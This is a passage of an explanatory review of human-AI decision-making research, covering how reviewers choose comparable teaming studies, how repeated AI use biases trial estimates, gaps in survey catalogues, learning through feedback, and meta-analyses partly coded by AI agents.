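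Meeting the standard doesn't make an experiment useful, either. The team describes an imaginary study in which participants see election forecasts and choose whether to vote. They earn 25 cents whenever their candidate wins, but their votes don't affect the simulated result. If the researchers explained this and charged participants for voting, the problem would be well defined, and the best decision would be never to vote. The study would then measure how many people misunderstood the rules, which is of little interest to designers of election forecasts.

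### Which studies count towards a claim about teams

A review can mislead even if every experiment in it is sound, because reviewers may combine studies that are evidence for different things. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Team Label, Different Evidence*, examined this problem in research on human-AI teaming. They call the set of studies that reviewers count as evidence for a claim its "denominator".

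Suppose a review reports that AI improved clinical teamwork in 8 of 10 studies. If six of the ten tested doctors working individually with an AI, and all six had positive results, then only four studies tested people working together, and two of those had positive results. The other six may be excellent studies, but they are evidence about AI advice to individual doctors.

In one paper in the audit, endoscopists reviewed videos of lesions with and without AI support. In another, doctors and nurses worked with an AI agent in simulated intensive care teams of four. Both could appear in a review of clinical human-AI teams, but only the intensive care study let researchers see whether clinicians spoke up or kept track of what their colleagues knew.

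Shi and colleagues collected titles and abstracts for 435 records and had 419 left after removing duplicates. They read 86 papers in full, 57 of which they had already selected for an earlier audit. They added the other 29 to cover settings with too few papers, such as clinics and classrooms. Before reading the 86 papers, they labeled 74 as probable core evidence, meaning direct evidence about an identifiable arrangement of people and AI. They labeled the other 12 as boundary cases, which might help explain how people work with AI but don't provide such evidence.

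| Label before full reading | Core | Boundary | Background or theory | Arrangement unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probable core (74) | 38 | 16 | 12 | 8 |
| Boundary (12) | 4 | 7 | 1 | 0 |

After reading the papers in full, the team moved 36 of the 74 probable core papers out of the core and 4 of the 12 boundary papers into it. Screening by title and abstract can therefore produce a badly wrong denominator. These figures don't imply that half of all teaming studies are mislabeled, because the team chose papers from areas where it expected mistaken comparisons to matter.

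Searching for terms such as "teamwork" or "coordination" doesn't reliably separate papers about several people from papers about one. The audit found 27 papers about one person with an AI and 23 about several people working as peers. In their descriptions of outcomes, 14 of the 27 and 20 of the 23 used such terms. A reviewer who selected papers by these terms would get 34, of which 14 (41%) involved only one person.

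Only 20 of the 86 papers specified, even in the full text, who could see the AI's output. This omission matters because a recommendation seen by only one doctor can directly affect only that doctor's judgement, whereas if the whole team sees it, a nurse can question it, and the discussion may affect the decision more than the recommendation does.

Shi and colleagues also ran Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol twice each to test whether language models could recover the labels without the full texts. The test was hard because abstracts were available for only 40 of the 86 papers. All four runs agreed on the arrangement in 59 papers, but in 20 of those (34%) their shared answer differed from the final label.

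The final labels are also open to dispute. Two of the human coders agreed on 9 of 16 arrangements (56%), and another pair on 7 of 15 (47%), before a lead researcher settled the disagreements. The language models matched the final labels in 56% to 58% of cases. Some of the models' apparent errors may therefore occur because the categories are hard to apply, even for people who have read the paper.

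The team proposes that reviewers check whether studies are comparable before pooling their results. For each paper, reviewers would record who the people are and how they relate to each other, what the AI does, who sees and controls its output, what process the study observed, and whether the outcome belongs to a person, a team or an organisation. They would combine results only if these match well enough for the claim. For trust, this would separate one doctor's trust in an AI from trust among colleagues and trust in the hospital that installed it. Most of the experiments in the surveys of AI-assisted decisions involve one person and one AI system, so they can support claims about how people use advice, but not about teamwork among people.

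### How repeated use changes the comparison

Participants also change during an experiment. They may learn when the AI fails, stop checking it, or tire of its warnings. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) defines four effects that a trial could estimate at a given time.

Suppose doctors who have never used an AI are right on 70% of scans, both at the start and after 100 scans. If they then use the AI for the first time, they are right on 80%. Doctors who have used it on all 100 scans are right on 74% with it, and on 67% if they then work without it.

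| Effect | Comparison after 100 scans | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | First use of the AI, compared with no use | +10 points |
| Habituation | Constant use, compared with first use | −6 points |
| Global | Constant use, compared with no use | +4 points |
| Skilling | AI removed after constant use, compared with no use | −3 points |

The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. A trial in which doctors use the AI only once would measure a gain of 10 points, but a hospital that introduced it permanently would gain only 4. The negative skilling effect is a loss of skill. If an AI harms decisions at first but helps later, doctors probably need training before they use it on patients. If the benefit shrinks, doctors may be following the AI too readily or ignoring it, and Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviews to find out which.

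In some trials, researchers randomly show or withhold the AI's advice on each case. A participant sees it on perhaps half of the cases, so her habits develop differently from those of someone who always uses it. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-Based Interventions with Human Decision Makers in Mind*, likewise show that under several models of how people respond to a predictive aid, one case depends on another, which violates assumptions behind the usual estimates.

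Wang and Baiocchi calculate the error for three simple patterns of behaviour. In one, people agree with the algorithm more often the more they have used it. In a long trial, the difference between the estimated effect and the true global effect approaches

$$\text{bias} = -(1 - p)(2\mu - 1)\beta$$

where $p$ is the share of cases with advice, $\mu$ is the algorithm's accuracy, and $\beta$ is how much constant use raises the chance that a person agrees with it. If half of the cases come with advice, the algorithm is right 80% of the time, and $\beta$ is 0.2, the bias is −0.06, so the trial understates the benefit by 6 percentage points.

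Growing agreement with the algorithm improves people's accuracy in this model because the algorithm is usually right and people are as likely to follow its wrong advice as its right advice. With the same numbers, the trial understates the benefit by 10 points if people gradually learn which advice to follow. If they instead trust the algorithm less after its mistakes ($\beta = -0.2$), the trial overstates the benefit by about 1 point. Real behaviour is surely more complicated, but researchers who ignore repeated use can't know whether their trial overstates or understates the benefit.

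The bail trial is a real example of researchers randomising advice across one judge's cases. They tested whether advice on earlier cases affected later decisions and found no sign that it did, but acknowledged that the test might have been too weak to detect an effect.

Wang and Baiocchi reviewed trials published from January 2023 to June 2026 to find out how common the problem is. Elicit, an AI tool for literature reviews, found 5,000 papers, screened them and extracted the data. One of the researchers then checked the 289 papers that passed and removed 43, leaving 246 papers with 274 trials. Every trial included people who used an algorithm more than once, but only 51 (18.6%) examined how its effect changed with use or lingered afterwards.

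The human check mattered a great deal, changing 95 labels for the trial's design and 36 for whether the trial dealt with repeated use, 22 of them from "no" to "yes". It didn't cover the papers that Elicit had rejected, so the review may have missed relevant trials. The 18.6% is best read as "roughly a fifth".

The trials differ in what they randomised:

| What the researchers assigned at random | Trials |
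|---|---|
| People | 189 |
| Individual decisions | 52 |
| Groups of people | 11 |
| Nothing, because everyone did each task first without AI and then with it | 21 |
| Not specified | 1 |

Of the 189 trials that randomised people, 65 had each person work both with and without AI, so habits from one period could carry over into the next. The 21 trials without randomisation have a similar weakness. Their "unaided" answers come from people who have used the AI on earlier cases and know they are about to see its advice, which may affect how hard they try.

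Wang and Baiocchi propose a design that separates the four effects. Some people always have the AI, some never do, and some start and others stop using it at different points. To measure the skilling effect after 100 cases, for example, researchers compare people who have just lost the AI with people who have never had it. The method assumes that the algorithm stays the same and gives a single recommendation, so it doesn't directly cover chat assistants, which adapt to their users.

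This design needs many participants. In simulations of the pattern with growing agreement, the design estimated the average global effect more accurately than case-by-case randomisation only with at least about 175 people when $\beta$ was 0.2, 833 at 0.1, and 3,678 at 0.05. The median trial in the review had 89 participants. Researchers with a small sample and no interest in the other three effects would do better to assign each person to have the AI always or never, as 124 of the trials did. That avoids the bias, but the result still applies only to the amount of use in the trial. Across all the trials, the median was 28 decisions per person, which may be too few for people to settle into the habits they would have after a year with the system.

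## What the catalogues show about gaps and comparability

Even a well-designed trial tests only a few of the arrangements that researchers could have chosen. Lai and colleagues sort tasks into nine domains and assistance elements into four groups, and Gomez and colleagues distinguish seven interaction patterns. Together, these categories allow

$$9 \times 4 \times 7 = 252$$

combinations. Each of the two surveys covers roughly 100 papers. If every paper in one of them tested a single combination, and no two papers tested the same one, about 150 combinations would still have no paper at all. Researchers also have to choose what to measure, and with Lai and colleagues' seven kinds of outcome the number rises to 1,764.

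### How thinly the studies are spread

The figure of 252 is only a rough guide. One of the nine domains, "others", covers tasks as different as spotting deceptive reviews and estimating a person's weight from a photograph. One interface can also combine several of the four groups of assistance, for example by showing a prediction, a confidence score and the model's overall accuracy. Counting every possible mix of the four groups separately gives 15 mixes and 945 combinations.

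Other problems make 252 too high. Lai and colleagues' group for workflow and user control includes asking people for their own answer before they see the AI's. That choice also defines the AI-follow pattern, so the multiplication counts it twice. Some combinations are also contradictory. For example, an AI can't give its answer to the decision task as secondary assistance, because that pattern covers only information that isn't an answer.

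For two of the three dimensions, there is no need to guess. In *Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet*, the reviewers state how often each pattern occurred in each of their 11 domains:

| Domain | AI-first | AI-follow | On request | Secondary | User adjusts | Delegation | AI-guided dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | 14 | 4 | 4 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Generic | 21 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
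| Finance and business | 6 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Artificial | 7 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Social media | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Labeling | 6 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Law | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Professional | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Education | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leisure | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Other | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two of the columns add up to slightly more than the survey's totals, probably because some papers have tasks in two domains.

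By Gomez and colleagues' own numbers, 32 of the 77 cells (42%) are empty, or 43% if their "others" pattern is included, although they write that most cells are zero. Another 12 cells contain a single sequence. The entries are also very uneven, with eight cells holding 45% of them and one cell, AI-first assistance with generic tasks, holding 13%.

Even the fuller cells contain fewer comparable experiments than their counts suggest. The 14 AI-first sequences in healthcare involve different medical tasks, and some show only a prediction while others add an explanation or a confidence score. Only a few may test whether explanations help doctors who see the AI's answer straight away, and those may measure different outcomes.

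### Which empty combinations matter

An empty cell in the table may not be a gap worth filling. For example, no sequence in the table involves delegation in law. Gomez and colleagues point out that ethical and legal considerations influence which patterns researchers choose. A court is unlikely to leave a bail decision entirely to software, so an experiment on this would have limited practical use.

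The empty cell for secondary assistance in law is more important, because it is close to how courts use risk scores. A judge who sees a defendant's score before deciding whether to release them is receiving secondary assistance, since the score doesn't determine the decision. In laboratory experiments, participants usually predict whether the defendant will be rearrested, so the same score is an answer to their task, and reviewers code it as AI-first or AI-follow.

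Healthcare has only one sequence with AI-guided dialogue, but the survey's search ended too early to cover much work with chat assistants.

Researchers need to test fewer combinations if their choices don't interact. Suppose that showing an explanation raises accuracy by 3 percentage points and asking for a first answer raises it by 2. If the effects add up, doing both raises accuracy by 5 points, and researchers don't need to test the two together. If this held for every choice, 18 numbers would describe all 252 combinations: one for a baseline arrangement, plus one for each of the 8 other domains, 3 other groups and 6 other patterns.

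However, the effects may interact. An explanation might help only people who have already formed an opinion, or only those who can check the explanation. In their 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues suspected such interactions, for instance between explanations and the type of AI, but had too few studies to detect them.

### Differences with several possible causes

Comparing the cells that do contain studies is also difficult, because certain design choices tend to occur together. For example, medical tasks usually combine high stakes with a need for expertise, while artificial tasks usually have neither.

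Suppose AI advice raises accuracy by 4 points in medical experiments and by 12 points in experiments with artificial tasks. The 8-point difference could come entirely from risk, entirely from expertise, or half from each. Risk could even reduce the benefit by 12 points while expertise increases it by 4. More experiments of the same two kinds would measure the 8-point difference more precisely but would not show which explanation is right.

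To tell whether expertise or high stakes is the cause, researchers need the less common tasks that involve one without the other. Chess requires expertise but has low stakes. People without medical training regularly have to decide whether their own symptoms need urgent treatment, and the stakes are high. If AI advice helped chess players as little as it helped doctors, expertise would be the more likely cause.

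Artificial and healthcare tasks differ in risk, in expertise, in how often the AI is simulated and in how often participants answer before seeing its advice. A difference in results between these domains could therefore come from the task, the participants, the AI or the order of steps.

Researchers can remove many of these alternatives by varying the task within one experiment. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment with the same interface, participant pool and AI accuracy for several tasks. Two of them had opposite results:

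| | Fake hotel reviews | Bird images |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 55% | 81% |
| AI alone | 73% | 73% |
| Person with AI | 69% | 90% |
| Compared with the better of the two alone | −4 points | +9 points |

Neither the interface nor the AI's accuracy can explain this contrast. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. This is plausible, but one task uses text and the other images. People can also learn to recognise birds by sight, whereas they have little idea what a fake review looks like. Researchers could test the suggestion directly by training some participants on the reviews and seeing whether they use the same advice better.

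### The gaps that reviewers name

Lai and colleagues' broadest criticism is that researchers study decisions in isolation. A participant sees a case, receives AI assistance, answers and moves on to the next. In a workplace, people are introduced to a system, fit it into their other duties, use it under time pressure and remember how it performed earlier. Lai and colleagues ask for field studies and long-term studies that include these factors.

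The catalogues also suggest that the format of the experiments has influenced which kinds of assistance researchers test. When participants make only 20 or 30 separate decisions, information about the case in front of them seems more useful than a description of how the model works or what data it learned from. A doctor who will use the system for years, however, might want that description first.

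The survey's table lists five papers with a training phase, including the income experiment, which had practice trials. A few practice cases are a very limited form of onboarding, the term Lai and colleagues use for introducing people to a system. There is some research on these gaps, but not much. The survey's reference list includes a 2020 evaluation in working clinics, by Beede and colleagues, of a system for detecting diabetic eye disease, and more recent research includes the bail trial with real judges.

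Combinations of assistance elements and the uncertainty of numerical estimates are also on Lai and colleagues' list of gaps.

Gomez and colleagues add that researchers mostly study turn-taking, in which the person and the AI act one after the other. But people who edit a document or watch a video with an AI may give and receive information at any moment. Gomez and colleagues also note that most experiments end when the participant decides, so participants don't experience the full consequences of their choices.

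### Whether participants can learn

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (first released December 2025, revised August 2026), Berger, Burton and colleagues identify a gap that could change the field's main result. They examined all 74 papers in Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis for features that help people learn, especially outcome feedback (telling participants the right answer after each case).

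Only 10 of the 74 studies had any condition with outcome feedback. These ten provided 98 of the 370 effect sizes, or 26%. Three of the ten examined how people's use of the AI changed over the session, and none compared a group that received feedback with one that didn't. The typical study had one session and no practice trials, and the median number of cases was 30.

Two people coded each study independently, and the lead author settled disagreements, so the count of ten is fairly reliable. The paper's second count, that 6 of 124 studies in Lai and colleagues' survey offered feedback, is less reliable. Lai and colleagues describe coding over 80 papers, not 124. Their table lists six papers under outcome feedback, but it leaves out the income experiment, which gave feedback after every case. The table probably lists only studies that examined the effects of feedback, not every study that provided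 it, so the true share is higher than 5%.

Berger and colleagues then compared the results and reported Bayes factors, which measure how much the data shift the odds in favour of a hypothesis. A factor of 1 means no shift, and a factor of 10 means the odds are ten times as high as before.

| Conditions | Effect sizes | Synergy (g) | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
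| Feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations with feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

The Bayes factor for a difference due to feedback was 2.4 overall, which is weak evidence, and 21 among conditions with explanations, which is strong evidence. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. An interaction like this would make it risky to study assistance elements one at a time, because an explanation may help people who can find out when it is misleading and harm those who can't.

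The evidence for this is thin. The result for explanations with feedback rests on 24 effect sizes from at most ten papers, and its interval includes zero, so it doesn't establish synergy even in that group. The studies with feedback may also differ from the others in ways that affect the result. Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis, adding each of the meta-analysis's other variables in turn, and the direction of the result never changed, but this can't rule out differences that nobody coded. They call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

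Immediate feedback is also easier to provide in a laboratory than in practice. A doctor may wait weeks for a biopsy result, and a judge who detains a defendant never learns what the defendant would have done if released. Berger and colleagues accept that late or unreliable feedback makes learning harder. Even if feedback produces synergy, many real decisions may resemble the experiments that gave no feedback.

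### What happens when researchers pool the results

Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis and its successor, *AutoAnalysis*, released in October 2026, test whether these experiments are similar enough to combine. The 2024 meta-analysis included experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that reported the performance of people alone, the AI alone and people with the AI. Only 74 of 5,126 papers met these criteria. *AutoAnalysis* covered experiments with generative AI and required only a comparison with people working alone.

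| | 2024 meta-analysis | *AutoAnalysis* |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Experiments | 106 | 451 |
| Effect sizes | 370 | 1,955 |
| Effect sizes with an AI-alone comparison | 370 | 171 |
| Augmentation (g) | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Synergy (g) | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Heterogeneity of augmentation ($I^2$) | 93.8% | 92.9% |
| Heterogeneity of synergy ($I^2$) | 97.7% | 93.8% |

The two analyses share almost no studies but have the same overall result. On average, people working with AI do better than people working alone, but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever is better.

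The first half of this result is less impressive than it sounds because, as Steyvers and Kumar (2024) point out in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, people can improve simply by always following an AI that is more accurate than they are. An experiment without an AI-alone comparison can't show whether the person contributed anything.

Few experiments with generative AI include that comparison. The synergy estimate in *AutoAnalysis* comes from 54 experiments and under 9% of the effect sizes, and Vaccaro and colleagues warn that these experiments may differ systematically from the rest. The 0.53 and the −0.35 are therefore averages over different sets of studies. The synergy estimate is also fairly sensitive to outliers. Removing the eight experiments that the analysts identified as outliers shrinks it from −0.35 to −0.20, which is still significantly below zero.

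*AutoAnalysis* can't be used to test most of what Lai and colleagues catalogued. It covers only generative AI, which excludes simple models, simulated AI and most of the deep learning models in the older survey, since those deep learning models mainly classified text and images. It also excludes work that has not been peer reviewed. However, it includes tasks in which people create content with AI, which Lai and colleagues left out. The 2024 meta-analysis is closer to the older survey, since about 85% of its effect sizes come from tasks in which people chose among fixed options.

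### What the heterogeneity means

The statistic $I^2$ is the share of the variation between effect sizes that does not come from sampling error. In a simplified form,

$$I^2 = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + v}$$

where $\tau^2$ is the variance of the true effects and $v$ is the typical variance due to chance. An $I^2$ of 92.9% means that the true effects vary about 13 times as much as chance would make the results vary.

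This doesn't directly show how far apart the effects are, because $v$ depends on sample size. If a typical experiment had 200 people in each of two groups, $v$ would be about 0.01 and $\tau$ about 0.36. With an average effect of 0.53, 95% of true effects would lie between roughly −0.2 and 1.2, and about 7% would be negative. With 36 people per group, the range would be −1.1 to 2.2, and about 27% would be negative.

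The confidence interval for augmentation in *AutoAnalysis* is much narrower, at 0.45 to 0.61, but it describes the average over all these experiments. A hospital predicting the effect of one particular system needs the wider range, which under either assumption includes some arrangements that make people perform worse.

### Coding by AI agents

AI agents did most of the work for *AutoAnalysis*. Vaccaro and colleagues began with 1,759 records from two databases and twelve earlier reviews. An agent then collected every paper that cited the eligible ones or was cited by them, and repeated the process as it found more. This produced 15,495 records. A second agent read the titles and abstracts and kept 2,403, and a third read the full texts and accepted 420 papers. An agent then recorded each paper's average scores, standard deviations and numbers of participants, as well as features such as the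 type of task and how the person and the AI worked together.

The screening agent ran on one GPT model, and the reviewing and extraction agents ran on another. The researchers had a Claude model check a random sample of 30 papers at each stage. Its decisions matched 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the full-text decisions, and it found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes in the extracted data. The full-text disagreements arose because the Claude model couldn't open the papers. The researchers also checked 30 papers per stage themselves, but they call this a sanity check.

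With samples this small, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 74% to 97% for screening and 66% to 93% for the full texts. Even if a check of 30 papers finds no errors, up to about one paper in ten could still contain errors.

Wrongly rejected papers are a bigger concern because they can't be detected from the results. The screening agent rejected about 84% of records, so a random sample of 30 would include around 25 rejections. If one of those 25 were a mistake, the same error rate across all rejections would mean about 520 wrongly rejected records. If these passed the full-text stage at the same rate as other papers, roughly 90 would have belonged in the analysis, which includes 420.

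Agreement between two AI models is also weaker evidence than agreement with an expert, since models from different companies may misread a paper in the same way. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge this and call for larger, independent audits. They report no errors in the extracted numbers but give no separate figure for the categories, such as whether an experiment involved a division of labour. The categories matter as much as the numbers when comparing types of experiment, and even people who have read a whole paper often disagree about them.

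### Too different to pool, or different enough to learn from?

With heterogeneity above 92%, a sceptic can argue that researchers should not calculate an average at all, because the average combines doctors with crowd workers and gains in speed with gains in accuracy, a mixture no real decision maker faces. Berger and colleagues make the related point that the result depends on which part of the design space researchers happened to sample. If most experiments give people no chance to learn, the average describes how people perform without that chance.

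Effect sizes also don't make results fully comparable, because they depend partly on how many cases each participant judges. Suppose AI help raises accuracy by 5 percentage points, from about 70%, in two experiments, and people's true ability has a standard deviation of 8 points in both. Each participant judges 15 images in one experiment and 500 in the other. The variation in scores due to luck has a standard deviation of about 12 points with 15 images, but only 2 with 500. The 5-point gain is therefore an effect size of 0.35 in the short experiment and 0.61 in the long one. In the 2024 paper, Vaccaro and colleagues note that studies measured accuracy on anywhere from 15 to 500 images, and that their model doesn't account for this kind of measurement error.

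The opposite view is that variation between experiments is a reason to pool them, as long as analysts use it to explain why effects differ. Vaccaro and colleagues compared groups of coded studies and found that synergy averaged 0.46 when people alone were better than the AI and −0.54 when the AI was better. A single experiment with one task could not have shown this. Berger and colleagues also got their result on feedback by adding a new code to existing data.

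This second view is more persuasive when a category has a clear meaning. For example, two reported scores are enough to determine whether people or the AI did better alone. "Explanation" is much less definite. The 2024 analysis found that the presence of an explanation made no significant difference, while *AutoAnalysis* found greater augmentation in experiments with explanations. Explanations from generative AI may be more useful, but the same code may also cover different kinds of help, since older explanations were often bar charts or highlighted words, whereas a language model's explanation can be a paragraph of argument.

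Coding experiments by their features also can't remove confounding between those features. For *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro and colleagues tested each feature separately, without correcting for the number of tests. They found greater augmentation and synergy where people and AI divided the work, but caution that this could reflect other features of those experiments. The 2024 analysis contained only three experiments in which researchers assigned separate subtasks to the person and the AI in advance, and the average synergy in those three, 0.22, did not differ significantly from zero.

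The averages are therefore useful summaries of what researchers have tried, but poor forecasts for any particular system. Comparisons between coded groups are a good source of hypotheses, but to confirm one, researchers have to vary the feature within an experiment while keeping everything else the same.

### Which recommendations later work took up

Lai and colleagues asked researchers to replicate results, pool them, share materials, agree on measures and develop common frameworks. Others have since done some of this, though not necessarily because of their survey.

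Meta-analysis is the clearest success. Within five years of the preprint, the field had two large meta-analyses, and Berger and colleagues could reanalyse the first because its data were open. Replication is harder to assess. The two meta-analyses agree about the overall pattern, but replication means running an experiment again with new participants.

Researchers have also produced many frameworks, including the scheme for task complexity, the seven interaction patterns and the archetypes for language models. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* adds another, which compares the strengths and weaknesses of people and AI in reasoning, memory and attention. On ethical matters, for instance, its table describes AI as good at enforcing rules but unable to bear responsibility. The framework may help someone design a team but would be hard to use for coding existing experiments.

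Lai and colleagues wanted a framework for assistance that started from what decision makers need. The interaction patterns and the archetypes instead came from published papers, so they mostly describe what researchers have already built. Having several frameworks also recreates some of the original problem. For example, "interaction pattern" has different meanings in different frameworks. There has been some reuse, though, and the two surveys can be compared only because Gomez and colleagues adapted Lai and colleagues' list of domains.

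Progress on common measures has been slower. Raees and Papangelis still found many measures of reliance in only 22 papers, including two ways of calculating over-reliance. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues repeated the call for shared standards, or "commensurability criteria", to cover benchmark tasks, minimum quality, payment, interaction processes and measures of performance. This suggests that the earlier recommendation had not had much effect by then.

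Researchers have only partly followed the call to study more than isolated decisions, since about a fifth of the trials that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed dealt with the effects of repeated use.

Sharing has improved most for summaries and least for raw data. Several later review teams published their coding of the studies, and Vaccaro and colleagues put their effect sizes online. But Berger and colleagues found few public datasets with each participant's answer to each case, and could examine learning during the session in only three studies. In those three, participants came to follow a better AI more closely only when they had useful signals to learn from. A study's average accuracy can't show such learning, because someone who improves steadily from 60% to 80% during a session has the same average as someone who stays at 70%.
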